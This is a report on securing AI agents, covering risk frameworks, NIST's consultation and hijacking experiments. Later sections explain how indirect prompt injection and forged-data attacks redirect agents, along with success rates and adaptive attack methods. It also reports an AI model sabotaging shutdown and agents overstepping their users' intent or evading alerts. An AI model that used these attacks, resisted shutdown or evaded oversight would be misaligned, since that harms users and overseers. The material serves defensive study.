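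An organisation using the framework scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, then acts on the risks that reach its own thresholds. Khoo and colleagues work through the example of an imaginary company's research agent that plans, converses and searches the web. They give injection 4 for impact, because the harm could spread beyond the system and damage the company's reputation, and 5 for likelihood, because real cases exist and an attacker needs no access to the system. The company's thresholds are 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, so it must act. Of the 38 risks that apply to this agent, 10 reach the thresholds, and these call for 17 controls. For an imaginary coding agent with more capabilities and a more cautious owner, 25 of 48 risks reach the owner's thresholds.

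The scores are judgements and are less precise than they look, and a company that wants fewer controls can raise its thresholds. At least three of the research agent's ten risks belong to capabilities it does not have, such as operating a screen, which looks like a numbering error. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that the framework has had no empirical evaluation.

This guidance also defines internet access narrowly, as searching for knowledge. The risks it lists under internet access do not include leaking private data through the address of a page the agent visits, or harming a website's owner. It says that capabilities can combine to create further risks, and leaves organisations to assess these after applying the controls. These combined risks are likely to be the most important ones for an agent with unrestricted internet access.

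### Formal standards

None of these documents is a standard formally adopted by a recognised standards body. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) has published such a standard on AI security in general, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list it as further reading but do not cite it for any of their recommendations on agents.

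The Frontier Model Forum points to established standards for the computers and networks that agents run on, such as ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Neither the Forum nor the agencies name a formal standard specifically for agents, and in March 2026 NIST was still collecting experts' views on agent security. A supplier could therefore run its servers in line with ISO/IEC 27001 and still sell an agent that checks its permissions only at start-up.

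### How the main controls work

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend checking an agent's permissions at every call, not just once. If a purchasing agent asks to change a contract, for example, the request goes to a separate service called a policy decision point, which checks which agent is asking and whether it may take that action as part of its current task. If the task is to reorder printer paper, the service refuses. The agent cannot widen its own permissions. For high-impact actions, the agent gets a credential only when it needs one, and the credential expires when the job ends, so anyone who steals it has little time to use it.

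How well this works depends on how well somebody has defined the task, and it fails if the attacker wants something the agent is allowed to do. Sotiropoulos gives the example of EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The victim only had to ask for a summary of an email thread, and Copilot leaked data using the victim's own permissions. A check against those permissions would not have stopped the leak. He concludes that verifying every request still matters but is not enough alone, and recommends giving agents narrower rights, checking the content they read, monitoring their use and separating duties.

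The agencies suggest separating duties through roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". A reader could browse the web but not make payments, leaving an actuator without web access to pay suppliers. The handoff between them also needs rules, because if the reader copies a hostile page word for word into its report, the injected instructions reach the agent that can make payments.

The agencies also want each agent to have its own identity, with unique cryptographic keys. A company keeps a register of approved agents and refuses any others. Agents and services prove their identities to each other before exchanging anything. If one agent starts behaving strangely, the company can revoke its keys and leave the others working. Organisations lose this advantage when several agents share one password that never changes, and anyone who steals it can pose as any of them.

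Separate identities would not have stopped the purchasing fraud, because the attacker worked through the real agent. Existing login systems also do not suit agents well. According to the Frontier Model Forum, OAuth 2.0, the technology behind many "log in with" buttons, assumes that a program behaves predictably and that the system has only one party's identity to check. An agent is less predictable and acts on behalf of someone else. The problem is harder outside the company, because websites the purchasing agent visits cannot consult the company's private register. The Forum suggests that agents and websites may need new web standards to establish trust.

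Under staged autonomy, operators gradually give an agent more access as it proves reliable. The purchasing agent might begin by drafting orders for a person to send, then place small orders with existing suppliers, and only later deal with new ones. Its operators would test it throughout and reduce its access after a failure. For internet access, the same approach could start with an allowlist of a few suppliers' sites and add others as needed.

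Deciding when an agent is ready for the next stage is difficult, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners set no threshold for it. They warn that agents may behave differently when they are being tested, and that small changes in wording can alter test results. They also write that gaps in current methods make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". If an agent goes a month without a security incident, that may mostly be because nobody attacked it, so an operator who promotes it on that basis may have little evidence that it is secure.

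The agencies treat human approval as the last check on consequential actions. The system's designers or operators decide in advance which actions need approval, based on their likely impact and reversibility. The agent doesn't decide, because it could be persuaded not to ask. A request to delete logs, for example, stays in quarantine until a person reviews it. The agencies suggest that several agents jointly approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a human also approve high-stakes ones. Approval by several agents may give less protection than it seems to, because emails written to fool one model often fool others, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found.

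An agent can also mislead the human who approves its actions. In Sotiropoulos's example, a false entry in Copilot's memory corrupts its check of a supplier payment. Copilot reports that the payment is safe because it has verified the policy requirements, and a finance worker approves the fraudulent payment. The approval step worked as designed, but the approver's only evidence came from the agent under review. The agencies recommend confirming critical facts against several sources. For a payment, this could mean comparing the bank details with the company's own supplier records, which takes longer than simply approving the request.

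### What the controls cost

That extra time is the main objection to all of these measures. An agent that can read only approved sites will miss a cheaper supplier whose site is not on the list. One that waits for permission before each order may save its owner little work, and people who get 40 requests a day will soon stop reading them. The Frontier Model Forum emphasizes this objection more than the agencies do. It says that restricting an agent's scope may make it less usable and that deployers should weigh the restrictions against the loss of usability. It also considers reviewing every output impractical when many agents work in parallel and influence one another.

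Until practices mature, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to put resilience, reversibility and the containment of risk ahead of efficiency. They say little about approval fatigue, though their advice to reserve approval for high-impact actions would limit the number of requests.

The Forum suggests that people could supervise whole workflows and step in only for consequential, sensitive or low-confidence actions. Deployers can also remove some dangers without adding approval prompts, for example by letting an email agent send messages only to approved recipients. Another safeguard stops agents from automatically opening web addresses that are not already publicly indexed, which blocks many of the addresses that attackers create to extract data.

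CaMeL, a research design that the Forum describes, turns the user's command into a program in a restricted language before the agent handles untrusted material. A custom interpreter then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and enforces rules about how it may be used. If the command was to summarise an email and save the summary, text inside the email cannot add a step that forwards the inbox. This protection does not depend on a model detecting the attack. However, CaMeL does not check whether the email is true, so a forged invoice would still produce a false summary.

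The agencies and the Forum disagree most clearly about sensitive work. The agencies want agents kept out of it, while the Forum says that some skilled and risk-tolerant users may be better placed to use agents for sensitive or high-stakes purposes. The Forum's members sell agents, and the valuable contracts are for high-stakes work. But an organisation that has already broken a flat prohibition may conclude that the rest of the agencies' advice isn't meant for it.

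Neither side gives figures for how much work the controls prevent or how quickly approvers stop paying attention. The Forum lists the effect of fatigue among the questions that still need research. For now, technical limits on recipients and addresses look like a better first choice than more approval requests, since they keep working when people are tired.

### Expert judgement and the record of incidents

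The agencies' five cases are invented and include no failure rates. They can show how a failure might happen and where a control would interrupt it, but a company can't use them to decide whether to spend its budget on new identities for its agents or on better approval screens.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) applies OWASP's ten categories to 451 documented cases. Every case fits at least one category, which is some evidence that the list is comprehensive. But 350 cases fit more than one, and the average case fits 2.14, so the categories do not separate kinds of failure very cleanly. The registry uses the categories as a search index and warns against reading them as a measure of severity or an estimate of real-world risk. Public records also omit incidents that companies keep private, and nobody knows how many agents were running without trouble.

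In August 2026, OWASP published a new edition of its older list, which covers language model applications in general. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) describes how two members of the working group tested the draft ranking against a large collection of incidents. They call their work exploratory and say it has not been peer reviewed. Because they tested the older list, their results don't directly apply to the ranking of risks from agents, but the agentic list needs this kind of check.

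Timing also limits the guidance. The agencies published in May 2026 and the Frontier Model Forum in June, before the July incidents in which agents under test acted against outside organisations. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners had warned that agents may bypass instructions to achieve their objectives, and told organisations to assume unexpected behaviour. But the victims in their five cases are the organisation running the agent and its customers. The NCSC, one of the six agencies, gave more attention to outsiders in its interim advice that August.

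## What experts told the US standards agency

In January 2026, four months before the Five Eyes agencies published their advice, CAISI asked the public how to secure AI agents. It set out its questions in NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026, docket NIST-2025-0035) and accepted comments until 9 March. AI developers, security firms, banks, think tanks and private individuals replied.

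### What CAISI asked

CAISI set aside the weaknesses that agents share with other software, such as faulty login systems, and asked about risks that come from the model. Its press release, NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, describes three sources of such risk:

- Adversarial data: the model reads something an attacker wrote, as when an accountancy practice's agent opens an email with an injected instruction.
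- Insecure models: someone tampered with the model before the practice got it, for example by planting corrupted examples in its training data, a technique called data poisoning.
- Uncompromised models that pursue the wrong thing: nobody has attacked the agent, but it still does damage, perhaps by deleting a client's records to finish a tidying job.

The consultation covered only agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves. CAISI did not want general comments on chatbots, or on criminals who use agents to hack.

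CAISI's questions fell under five topics. It asked which threats are unique to agents, where existing cyber security practice might not suit them, and how an operator could limit an agent's environment by technical means. In question 4(e), it asked whether agents are already "widely deployed on the open internet" and how anyone could track their traffic there. In question 4(c), it asked how well operators manage an agent's dealings with others, including people who are not using it.

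CAISI listed nine questions for respondents who were short of time to answer first. The list omitted questions 4(c) and 4(e), which bear most directly on open internet access and on harm to outsiders. The replies were therefore likely to cover more fully how an organisation can protect itself.

### Who replied, and where they agreed

More than 930 organisations and individuals sent comments, according to the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive, which took the figure from the docket. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) put the number of substantive comments at just over 80. They do not explain how they decided which were substantive.

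In May, NIST published its own analysis, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (NIST AI 800-5; Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). It reports that commenters widely agreed that agents bring novel security threats, that security worries are holding back adoption, and that the basic principles of cyber security still apply but need adapting. Commenters wanted the government to offer guidance on implementation, help organisations share information and promote standards.

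CAISI's questions encouraged these answers. It asked about "unique" threats to agents and said in its request that security problems could hold back widespread adoption. Companies that sell protection for agents had good reason to comment, while a security engineer who thought agents posed no new threat had little. The 930 comments are therefore not a representative sample of expert opinion. Estimating what share of security professionals hold a view would require surveying people who had not volunteered.

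Wallsten and Oh Lam found that commenters generally ranked indirect prompt injection as the top threat and did not accept a model's own resistance as a sufficient defence. Security firms such as CrowdStrike benefit if customers believe this, since they can sell the extra protection. Agreement from companies that train models is stronger evidence, because they have more reason to play the problem down. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, wrote in its filing that "No model will ever be perfectly robust to all adversarial inputs".

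The number of filings that repeat a claim is a poor guide to how well supported it is. For example, two think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, both cited experiments in which attacks beat defences more than 90 per cent of the time. Anthropic stated that its list of attacks on agents came from its own research and simulated attacks, not from observed incidents. Some filings did cite real cases. *Public Comment Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a foreign policy think tank, cited a February report by the security company Koi on 341 malicious add-ons for an agent.

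Commenters most often recommended least privilege, isolation and monitoring while the agent runs. Cognition AI, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued that containers isolate an agent too weakly because they share the core of the host computer's operating system. It preferred virtual machines, which imitate a separate computer. Virtual machines also need careful setup, which the container in the Auto-GPT attack lacked.

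Commenters disagreed about how far to rely on defences that themselves use AI. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) recommends combining fixed rules with "dynamic, reasoning-based defenses". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, wanted fixed rules to come first. Its *NIST RFI Response* (Mallah, 2026) argues that an agent able to deceive a human reviewer could in principle deceive an AI reviewer too, whereas a fixed rule "cannot be deceived because it does not reason". Fixed rules can still be wrong or incomplete.

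They also disagreed about how new the problem is. Mallah considers the threats fundamentally different from those facing ordinary software. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, called agents an evolution of AI rather than a new paradigm, according to a summary by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. The disagreement matters little because both wanted NIST to extend its existing frameworks.

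### How tightly to limit internet access

Mallah wrote that the attack surface of an internet-facing agent is, in principle, the entire internet. He recommends dividing up networks and restricting each agent to an allowlist. He would also require a person to authorise any action that is irreversible or affects the outside world, and make permissions expire unless renewed.

Under these rules, the accountancy practice's agent could not follow a link from the tax authority's website to a site nobody had listed, and it would need a person's approval before submitting a form. Mallah does not estimate the cost of these rules, which the Future of Life Institute would not bear because it sells no agents.

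ICBA, which represents American community banks, made a milder request. It asked for "constrained deployments by default" in high-risk environments and asked NIST to treat agents as a higher-risk category of AI. It also proposed a "Know Your Agent" approach, in which a bank can tell which agent is acting, what it may do and who approved that. The idea would be familiar to banks because they already have to check who their customers are.

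The Cybersecurity Coalition, which represents companies that use and secure agents, argued that an agent's risk depends heavily on its environment, so an organisation has to know the agent's permissions, its connections and which systems it could reach next. The coalition emphasised logging, monitoring and the ability to step in. These measures suit an office network better than the open internet, where an agent's email to a stranger may already have been sent by the time it is logged.

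Anthropic, which sells agents that browse the web, called the open web "an unusually adversarial environment for an agent". It first released its browser agent, Claude in Chrome, to about a thousand subscribers, and added safeguards based on their experience before offering it to all paying users. In March 2026 the product was still a research preview. The filing gives no figures on attacks during the trial, so it is unclear how much the safeguards helped.

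Anthropic did not recommend a standard limit on internet access. It described outgoing traffic as the choke point for data leaving a system, but said that tighter restrictions must be weighed against what the agent can do. An agent behind a tight boundary can work with few interruptions, while one on a more open network needs a person to approve more of its actions. Anthropic also argued that much of the economic value of agents depends on their ability to act on the open web. That may be true, but the company has a commercial interest in the claim.

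Anthropic's main proposal for the open web was that agents should identify themselves, so that website owners could tell them from malicious bots and decide how to treat them. It feared that companies operating between agents and websites would block or charge agents that identified themselves, which would reward developers for disguising theirs. In another filing, summarised by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the Better Identity Coalition pointed out that existing bot detectors mostly try to block automation and cannot recognise an agent that has a person's permission to act.

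That August, the NCSC asked organisations to make it possible for the victim of a misbehaving agent to find out whom to call. Identification would help with this, but it would not stop the agent.

Nobody yet knows how many people this argument affects. In its answer to question 4(e), Anthropic said that agents increasingly operate on the open internet, but it gave no number.

### Agents that do harm without an attacker

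Anthropic and Mallah both gave detailed answers about the third of CAISI's risk sources, the uncompromised model that pursues the wrong thing, but they had very different failures in mind.

Anthropic gave mundane examples. In one, a user tells an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person, meaning only the messages that fit both descriptions, but the agent deletes every message that fits either. Another agent has no email access, so it passes on a message by editing a calendar invitation's description. A third can't open the personnel system but works out employees' salaries from budgets, offer letters and public information.

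In each case the agent stays within its permissions and pursues the goal its user gave it. Anthropic argued that NIST's existing documents have no term for this. NIST defines a cyber security incident as an event that happens "without lawful authority" and endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data. The salary agent had permission to read every document it used. NIST's guide to handling incidents gives seven examples, and each begins with "an attacker". According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Microsoft made a similar complaint about NIST's definition.

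The gap exists, but Anthropic has an interest in how NIST fills it. If the official vocabulary describes a harmful act as a failure without a malfunction, a customer may find it harder to argue that the product was defective.

All three examples also involve the user's own files and colleagues. The old definition works better when an agent breaks into a stranger's server, because the agent has no lawful authority there. Better terminology would still not give the server's owner any say over the agent's permissions.

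Mallah was more worried about an agent that works against its owner. He described a "synthetic insider threat", an agent with legitimate access that slowly gathers data and credentials through individually permitted steps while avoiding behaviour that would trigger an alert. As evidence that models can resist control, he cited Palisade Research tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. He wanted NIST to treat such results as a baseline.

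These tests show that a model can behave this way in a staged situation, but not how often an agent in an accountancy practice would. Mallah himself argues that models can recognise when someone is testing them, and that a result is not valid unless the testers have controlled for this. The shutdown tests would have to meet the same standard. His advice to watch for agents that collect more credentials than their tasks require is useful even if no agent ever becomes an insider threat, because it will also catch agents that have been hijacked or carelessly set up.

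Mallah and Anthropic both thought that human approval has limits as a safeguard. Mallah wrote that an organisation can keep the formal power to shut an agent down after its staff have lost the skill to do the work themselves. In Anthropic's data on its own customers, experienced users of Claude Code, its coding agent, let actions through automatically about twice as often as new users did, but they also interrupted the agent more often. The company concluded that oversight had moved rather than decreased.

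The figures support a weaker conclusion. Users who stop approving actions in advance have more actions left to interrupt, so more interruptions don't necessarily mean that they supervise the agent as well as before. The data also doesn't show whether users stepped in before or after the damage. The timing matters more when an agent sends an email than when it edits a file, because a programmer can undo the edit. Anthropic acknowledges that no single company's customers are representative, and it asked NIST to encourage others to publish similar research.

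### Requirements or voluntary guidance

NIST had already said that the comments would inform voluntary guidelines, but trade groups still urged it to keep them voluntary. The American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute asked for voluntary guidance that favours no particular technology, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, BPI urge adoption of voluntary guidance for agentic AI use* (2026). The two groups, whose members already answer to financial regulators, wanted practical examples that would help banks comply without committing them to one design. CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications companies, warned that blanket rules could hold back useful agents without making anyone much safer.

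The best argument on this side came from Anthropic, which said that developers are still trying very different designs, and that a rule written now could lock in one of them before anybody knows which is easiest to secure. It asked the government for "facilitation over prescription", meaning measurement, testing and information sharing. TechNet, a technology industry group, preferred standards that set a required result and let companies choose the method. It cited aviation as a model because regulators there tied standards to risk and did not impose a single aircraft design.

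The comparison with aviation is awkward for TechNet because aviation standards are binding, and a standard based on results requires someone to measure the results. Anthropic said in its filing that there is no agreed way to measure agent security. Until there is, customers would have no good way to check a company's claim that it meets such a standard.

Mallah also cited aviation, but for its mandatory incident reporting. He wanted a light reporting duty for agents above a certain capability or scale of use, because companies have reasons to keep failures quiet and no single organisation can see the overall pattern. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily disclosed serious incidents that summer, but nobody outside the companies can tell what went unreported. A reporting duty also avoids the problem of timing, since it doesn't dictate how anyone builds an agent.

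Mallah also proposed a compulsory list of every component in an agent, minimum security requirements for agents that the federal government buys, and official confirmation that existing liability law covers the harm agents cause. He expected clear liability to change companies' behavior the most.

Wallsten and Oh Lam doubt it will matter much whether a NIST standard is voluntary or mandatory. They expect courts to use a published standard to judge whether a company took reasonable care, and government buyers and insurers to write it into their terms. These are largely the same pressures that Mallah wants to apply. A bank that ignored NIST's voluntary advice on limiting an agent's network access might have trouble defending itself after a leak, even if it broke no rule.

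The details of NIST's guidance could matter even without a law behind it. Wallsten and Oh Lam point out that several companies each want NIST to adopt their own way of identifying agents, and every other company might then have to build around the chosen design. They say ACT, an association of app developers, was the only commenter to raise the effect on competition directly. This overlooks TechNet, which wanted compatible identification systems so that new companies would not be locked out, as Cybersecurity Dive reported.

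### What NIST has done since

CAISI launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative while the consultation was still open. The initiative supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols for agents, and research on agent security and identity, according to the American National Standards Institute's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). This is close to what Anthropic and the trade groups requested, though CAISI chose the approach before most of them replied.

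NIST also sought comments on a concept paper about how agents should prove their identity and authority. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) gave the deadline as 2 April and noted that NIST was planning separate listening sessions on what prevents organisations, including financial ones, from adopting AI.

A set of control overlays is the work most likely to give engineers specific instructions. NIST's SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security controls for all kinds of computer systems. An overlay is a selection of the controls that matter for one kind of system, adapted to that system. Commenters including Amazon and Microsoft had asked for such additions. For an agent that browses the web, an overlay could turn the general control on outgoing traffic into a specific instruction about which addresses to allow.

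NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline*, published in January 2026, lists five volumes, with agents last in the schedule. The first is an overview, the second covers AI that makes predictions, and the fifth covers single agents and groups of agents. NIST planned to release drafts of the first two by the end of June 2026 and the other drafts during 2026 and 2027, and to complete the series in 2027. In late August 2026, NIST's project page still described both agent overlays as proposed.

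According to the same page, the overlays will focus on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users. Anthropic had told NIST that this traditional list leaves out many of the harms an agent can cause by acting in the world.

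## Experiments that try to hijack agents

Anthropic told CAISI that there is no agreed way to measure agent security. The closest substitute is a controlled attack, in which researchers plant hostile content where an agent will read it and count how often the agent obeys. The results depend heavily on the attacker. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a current open-weight model, resisted every attack in one company's test but failed in 99 of 100 scenarios in another's.

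### How a hijacking test works

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. One email is a marketing message with a gap where the attacker can write anything. The attacker tries to make the assistant mark another email, about a contract deadline, as read and leave it out of the summary. If this works, the user misses the deadline and has no reason to suspect an attack.

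The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Testers often report it alongside utility, the share of users' tasks that the agent completes, because an agent that does very little is hard to hijack. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanies the company's first open-weight model, describes a test in which Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra carried out the attacker's goal in only 4.6 per cent of attacked runs. But it completed only 22 per cent of the tasks when nobody was attacking it.

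The measured success rate of attacks depends on how the results are judged. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 40 tasks, reports that attacks compromised an average of 19.6 per cent of runs when a language model judged the results, and 15.4 per cent when a rule-based check did. It also found that no model explicitly refused in more than 1 per cent of runs, so an agent that resists an attack probably continues its task without its user learning of the attempt.

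These tests reveal little about what an agent does when there is no attacker. Reflection graded its attack-free runs on whether the agent completed the user's task, so an agent that guessed a stranger's password to complete it would have received full marks.

### The January 2025 test

An early experiment by CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, showed how quickly a good score can become outdated. The experiment, which NIST describes in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, used AgentDojo, a free testing framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging program Slack. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that had best resisted AgentDojo's attacks.

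The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. CAISI and UK AISI staff then wrote new attacks tailored to this model. They developed the attacks on some of the workspace tasks and tested them on others, to check that they didn't work only on the tasks used to develop them. The best new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the system an agent works in.

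CAISI also added more serious goals, such as getting the agent to download and run an unknown program or to send a phishing email to everyone the user was meeting that day. The average success rate across five goals was 57 per cent. That average covered both a harmless email to a stranger and a scheme to steal files, delete the originals and demand a ransom, so it does not show which attack was most worrying. CAISI worried most about the malicious program, because that attack often succeeded and could lead to many others.

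Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now two years old, so the 81 per cent figure is weak evidence about current models. The finding about method still holds: the 11 per cent figure reflected the age of the attacks as much as the strength of the model.

### The Gray Swan competition

Two government teams can devise only a limited number of attacks, so later tests included the public. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a month-long contest in which participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 60,000 times.

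Gray Swan, an AI security company, then ran the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, which focused on indirect injection. UK AISI and several AI developers sponsored it, and CAISI helped with the analysis. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, without knowing which model was which.

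The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code, or operate a computer through its screen. In most, an attack counted only if the agent performed the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the reply. Gray Swan required concealment because users tend to read the final reply and skip the long log of steps behind it.

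Participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded, or about 3 per cent. They hijacked every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attempt succeeded against Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. These scenario counts probably also matter to someone deciding whether to give an agent a mailbox, since a real attacker needs only one success.

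More capable models were not reliably safer. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with models' scores on a difficult science exam and found a weak relationship that could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar exam scores, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. The developer's training methods seemed to matter more than capability.

Attacks succeeded in 4.8 per cent of attempts on tool-calling agents, 3.1 per cent on agents operating a screen and 2.5 per cent on coding agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst when operating a screen, with 16.2 per cent of attacks on it succeeding. The lower rate for coding may be partly an artefact, because those scenarios came from real coding sessions and may have looked more like the models' safety training.

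After the contest, Gray Swan reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus. An attack that beats the best model will therefore probably work on many others, but an attacker who practises on a weak open-weight model may learn little about beating the best ones. One family of nearly identical attacks, which presented the conversation as a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

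The rules favoured the attackers in some ways. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their text, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. Gray Swan also asked the developers to turn off any separate filters, and most of the models ran without their extended reasoning mode. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single message. That is fair given how much the attackers knew, but a more skilled or more persistent attacker could still have done better.

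### From a success rate to a risk

A success rate of 0.5 per cent sounds low, but an agent that browses all day reads a lot of pages. Suppose it reads 200 hostile pages, each with an independent 0.5 per cent chance of hijacking it. It resists any one page with probability 0.995, so the chance that at least one page succeeds is

1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 0.63

or about 63 per cent. At Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 8.5 per cent, the agent would reach about the same risk after only 11 hostile pages.

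The calculation assumes that each page has the same chance of success, regardless of what happened with the others. In the competition, successes rose roughly in line with attempts for every model, so the participants were not running out of ideas. This gives the assumption some support.

The assumption probably overstates the risk from a single attack copied many times. If a model reliably ignores a particular text, posting it on 200 pages achieves little. CAISI saw something like this when it repeated each of its five attacks 25 times and the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent. If each attempt had an independent 57 per cent chance, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded. Some goals were much harder to achieve than others, and repetition doesn't help much with a goal that the agent almost never carries out.

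The assumption understates the risk from an attacker who adapts. The 0.5 per cent is an average over everything people tried, including many bad ideas. An attacker can test ideas privately on the same model and publish only the one that works. When Gray Swan reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. If each page had a 50 per cent chance of hijacking the agent, an agent that read five pages would have a 97 per cent chance of being hijacked. These attacks were written for particular scenarios, though, so the attacker would need a good idea of what the agent was doing when it reached the page.

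The other unknown is how many hostile pages an agent encounters. Hijacking tests don't measure this, because they plant hostile content in every attacked run. People have found injected instructions on the public web, but if only one page in 10,000 contained an attack, an agent reading 200 pages a day would take 27 years to encounter 200 attacks. A mailbox is more exposed than a browser, because an attacker who knows the address can send 200 emails in an afternoon.

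### Newer models and attackers that adapt

Developers' own figures for recent models are much better than the early results. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) say in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report, that fixed attacks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. In its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, its newest model, Google says that by autumn 2026 fewer than 1 per cent of attacks carried over from Gray Swan's arena worked on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

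Reflection's figures are also self-reported. The company tested 11 open-weight models, including its own model, Beam, with one fixed message disguised as coming from the user. The agents worked in two simulated environments, one based on AgentDojo. Beam carried out the attacker's goal in 3.1 per cent of attacked runs in one environment and 3.6 per cent in the other. The worst model, Inkling 1T, did so in 43 and 45 per cent. Five competitors did better than Beam in both environments, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was never hijacked in 1,509 runs. Reflection had little reason to invent results that put Beam behind several competitors, but it did choose the attack. It says that the results do not measure robustness to attackers who adapt. The results also do not show how an agent would fare while browsing live websites.

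Kurakin and colleagues tested an attacker that does adapt, a group of 16 AI agents working in eight pairs. Each agent writes a hostile text, tries it on the target model and revises it based on the model's response. The agents share notes and can look up the best attempts so far. Each agent gets 20 tries per scenario, so the group has up to 320.

In each of the 100 scenarios, the attacker has to make the agent take a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, such as recording somebody's blood pressure while booking a tutoring session. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals to separate a model's ability to resist injected instructions from its ability to recognize dangerous actions. A model that readily follows injected instructions might still stop when the requested action looks dangerous, and a test with only dangerous goals would count that as resistance. They also point out that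 individually harmless steps can add up to harm, as when ransomware lists files, encrypts them and deletes the originals.

The table shows Reflection's results for three models, with one figure for each of Reflection's environments. It also shows the results of Google's test, in which Gemini 4 Argon powered the attacking agents.

| Target model | Reflection: runs hijacked by one fixed attack | Google: scenarios hijacked within 150 tries | Google: scenarios hijacked within 320 tries |
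|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not tested | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Not tested | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Not tested | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Not tested | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% and 0.2% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.1% and 0.0% | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% and 0.0% | 99% | 99% |

Adaptation explains only part of the gap between the two tests. Reflection counted individual runs, while Google counted a scenario as lost if any one of up to 320 tries worked. If one try in 320 worked in every scenario, the attack success rate would be 0.3 per cent by Reflection's measure and 100 per cent by Google's. The harmless goals probably also made Google's test harder to pass. The results therefore don't show that Gemini 4 Argon, at 34 per cent in Google's test, is far less secure than Claude Opus 4.5 was at 0.5 per cent in the competition.

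The comparison between attackers is more informative because only the attacking model changes. When the older Gemini 3.7 Flash powered the attacking agents, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios for 150 tries. When Argon attacked another copy of itself, it succeeded in 13 scenarios, because it was better at making the unwanted action look like a necessary step in the user's task. A model's score can therefore get worse just because attackers get access to a better model.

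Google has an interest in these results, since its own model came first. It compared Argon only with older Gemini models and open-weight ones, so the ranking doesn't show how Argon compares with the latest models from Anthropic or OpenAI. But the main finding is unflattering to Google too, because its most resistant model failed in a third of the scenarios when tested with its outside filters turned off.

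### Forged data

All of these attacks try to get the agent to follow an instruction. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) describes attacks that deceive the agent about where its data came from, without giving it a new instruction.

When an email tool passes a message to a model, it labels the sender, subject and body. The mail service fills in the sender field, so the agent has some reason to trust that field, but whoever sent the email wrote the body. In agent data injection, the attacker writes a body that imitates these labels. For example, a stranger could send an accounting firm one email that its agent reads as two, the second apparently from the senior partner.

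Choi and colleagues set out the difference formally. Let *I* be the agent's instructions, *T* the data it can trust, such as the sender's address, and *U* the data it can't, such as the body. The attacker can add text *A* only to *U*. In ordinary instruction injection, the model behaves almost as if *A* were part of its instructions:

model(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ model(*I* + *A*, *T*, *U*)

In data injection, it behaves almost as if *A* were trusted data:

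model(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ model(*I*, *T* + *A*, *U*)

In the second case, the agent is still doing what its user asked. If the user asked it to act on the senior partner's emails, it acts on the forged one.

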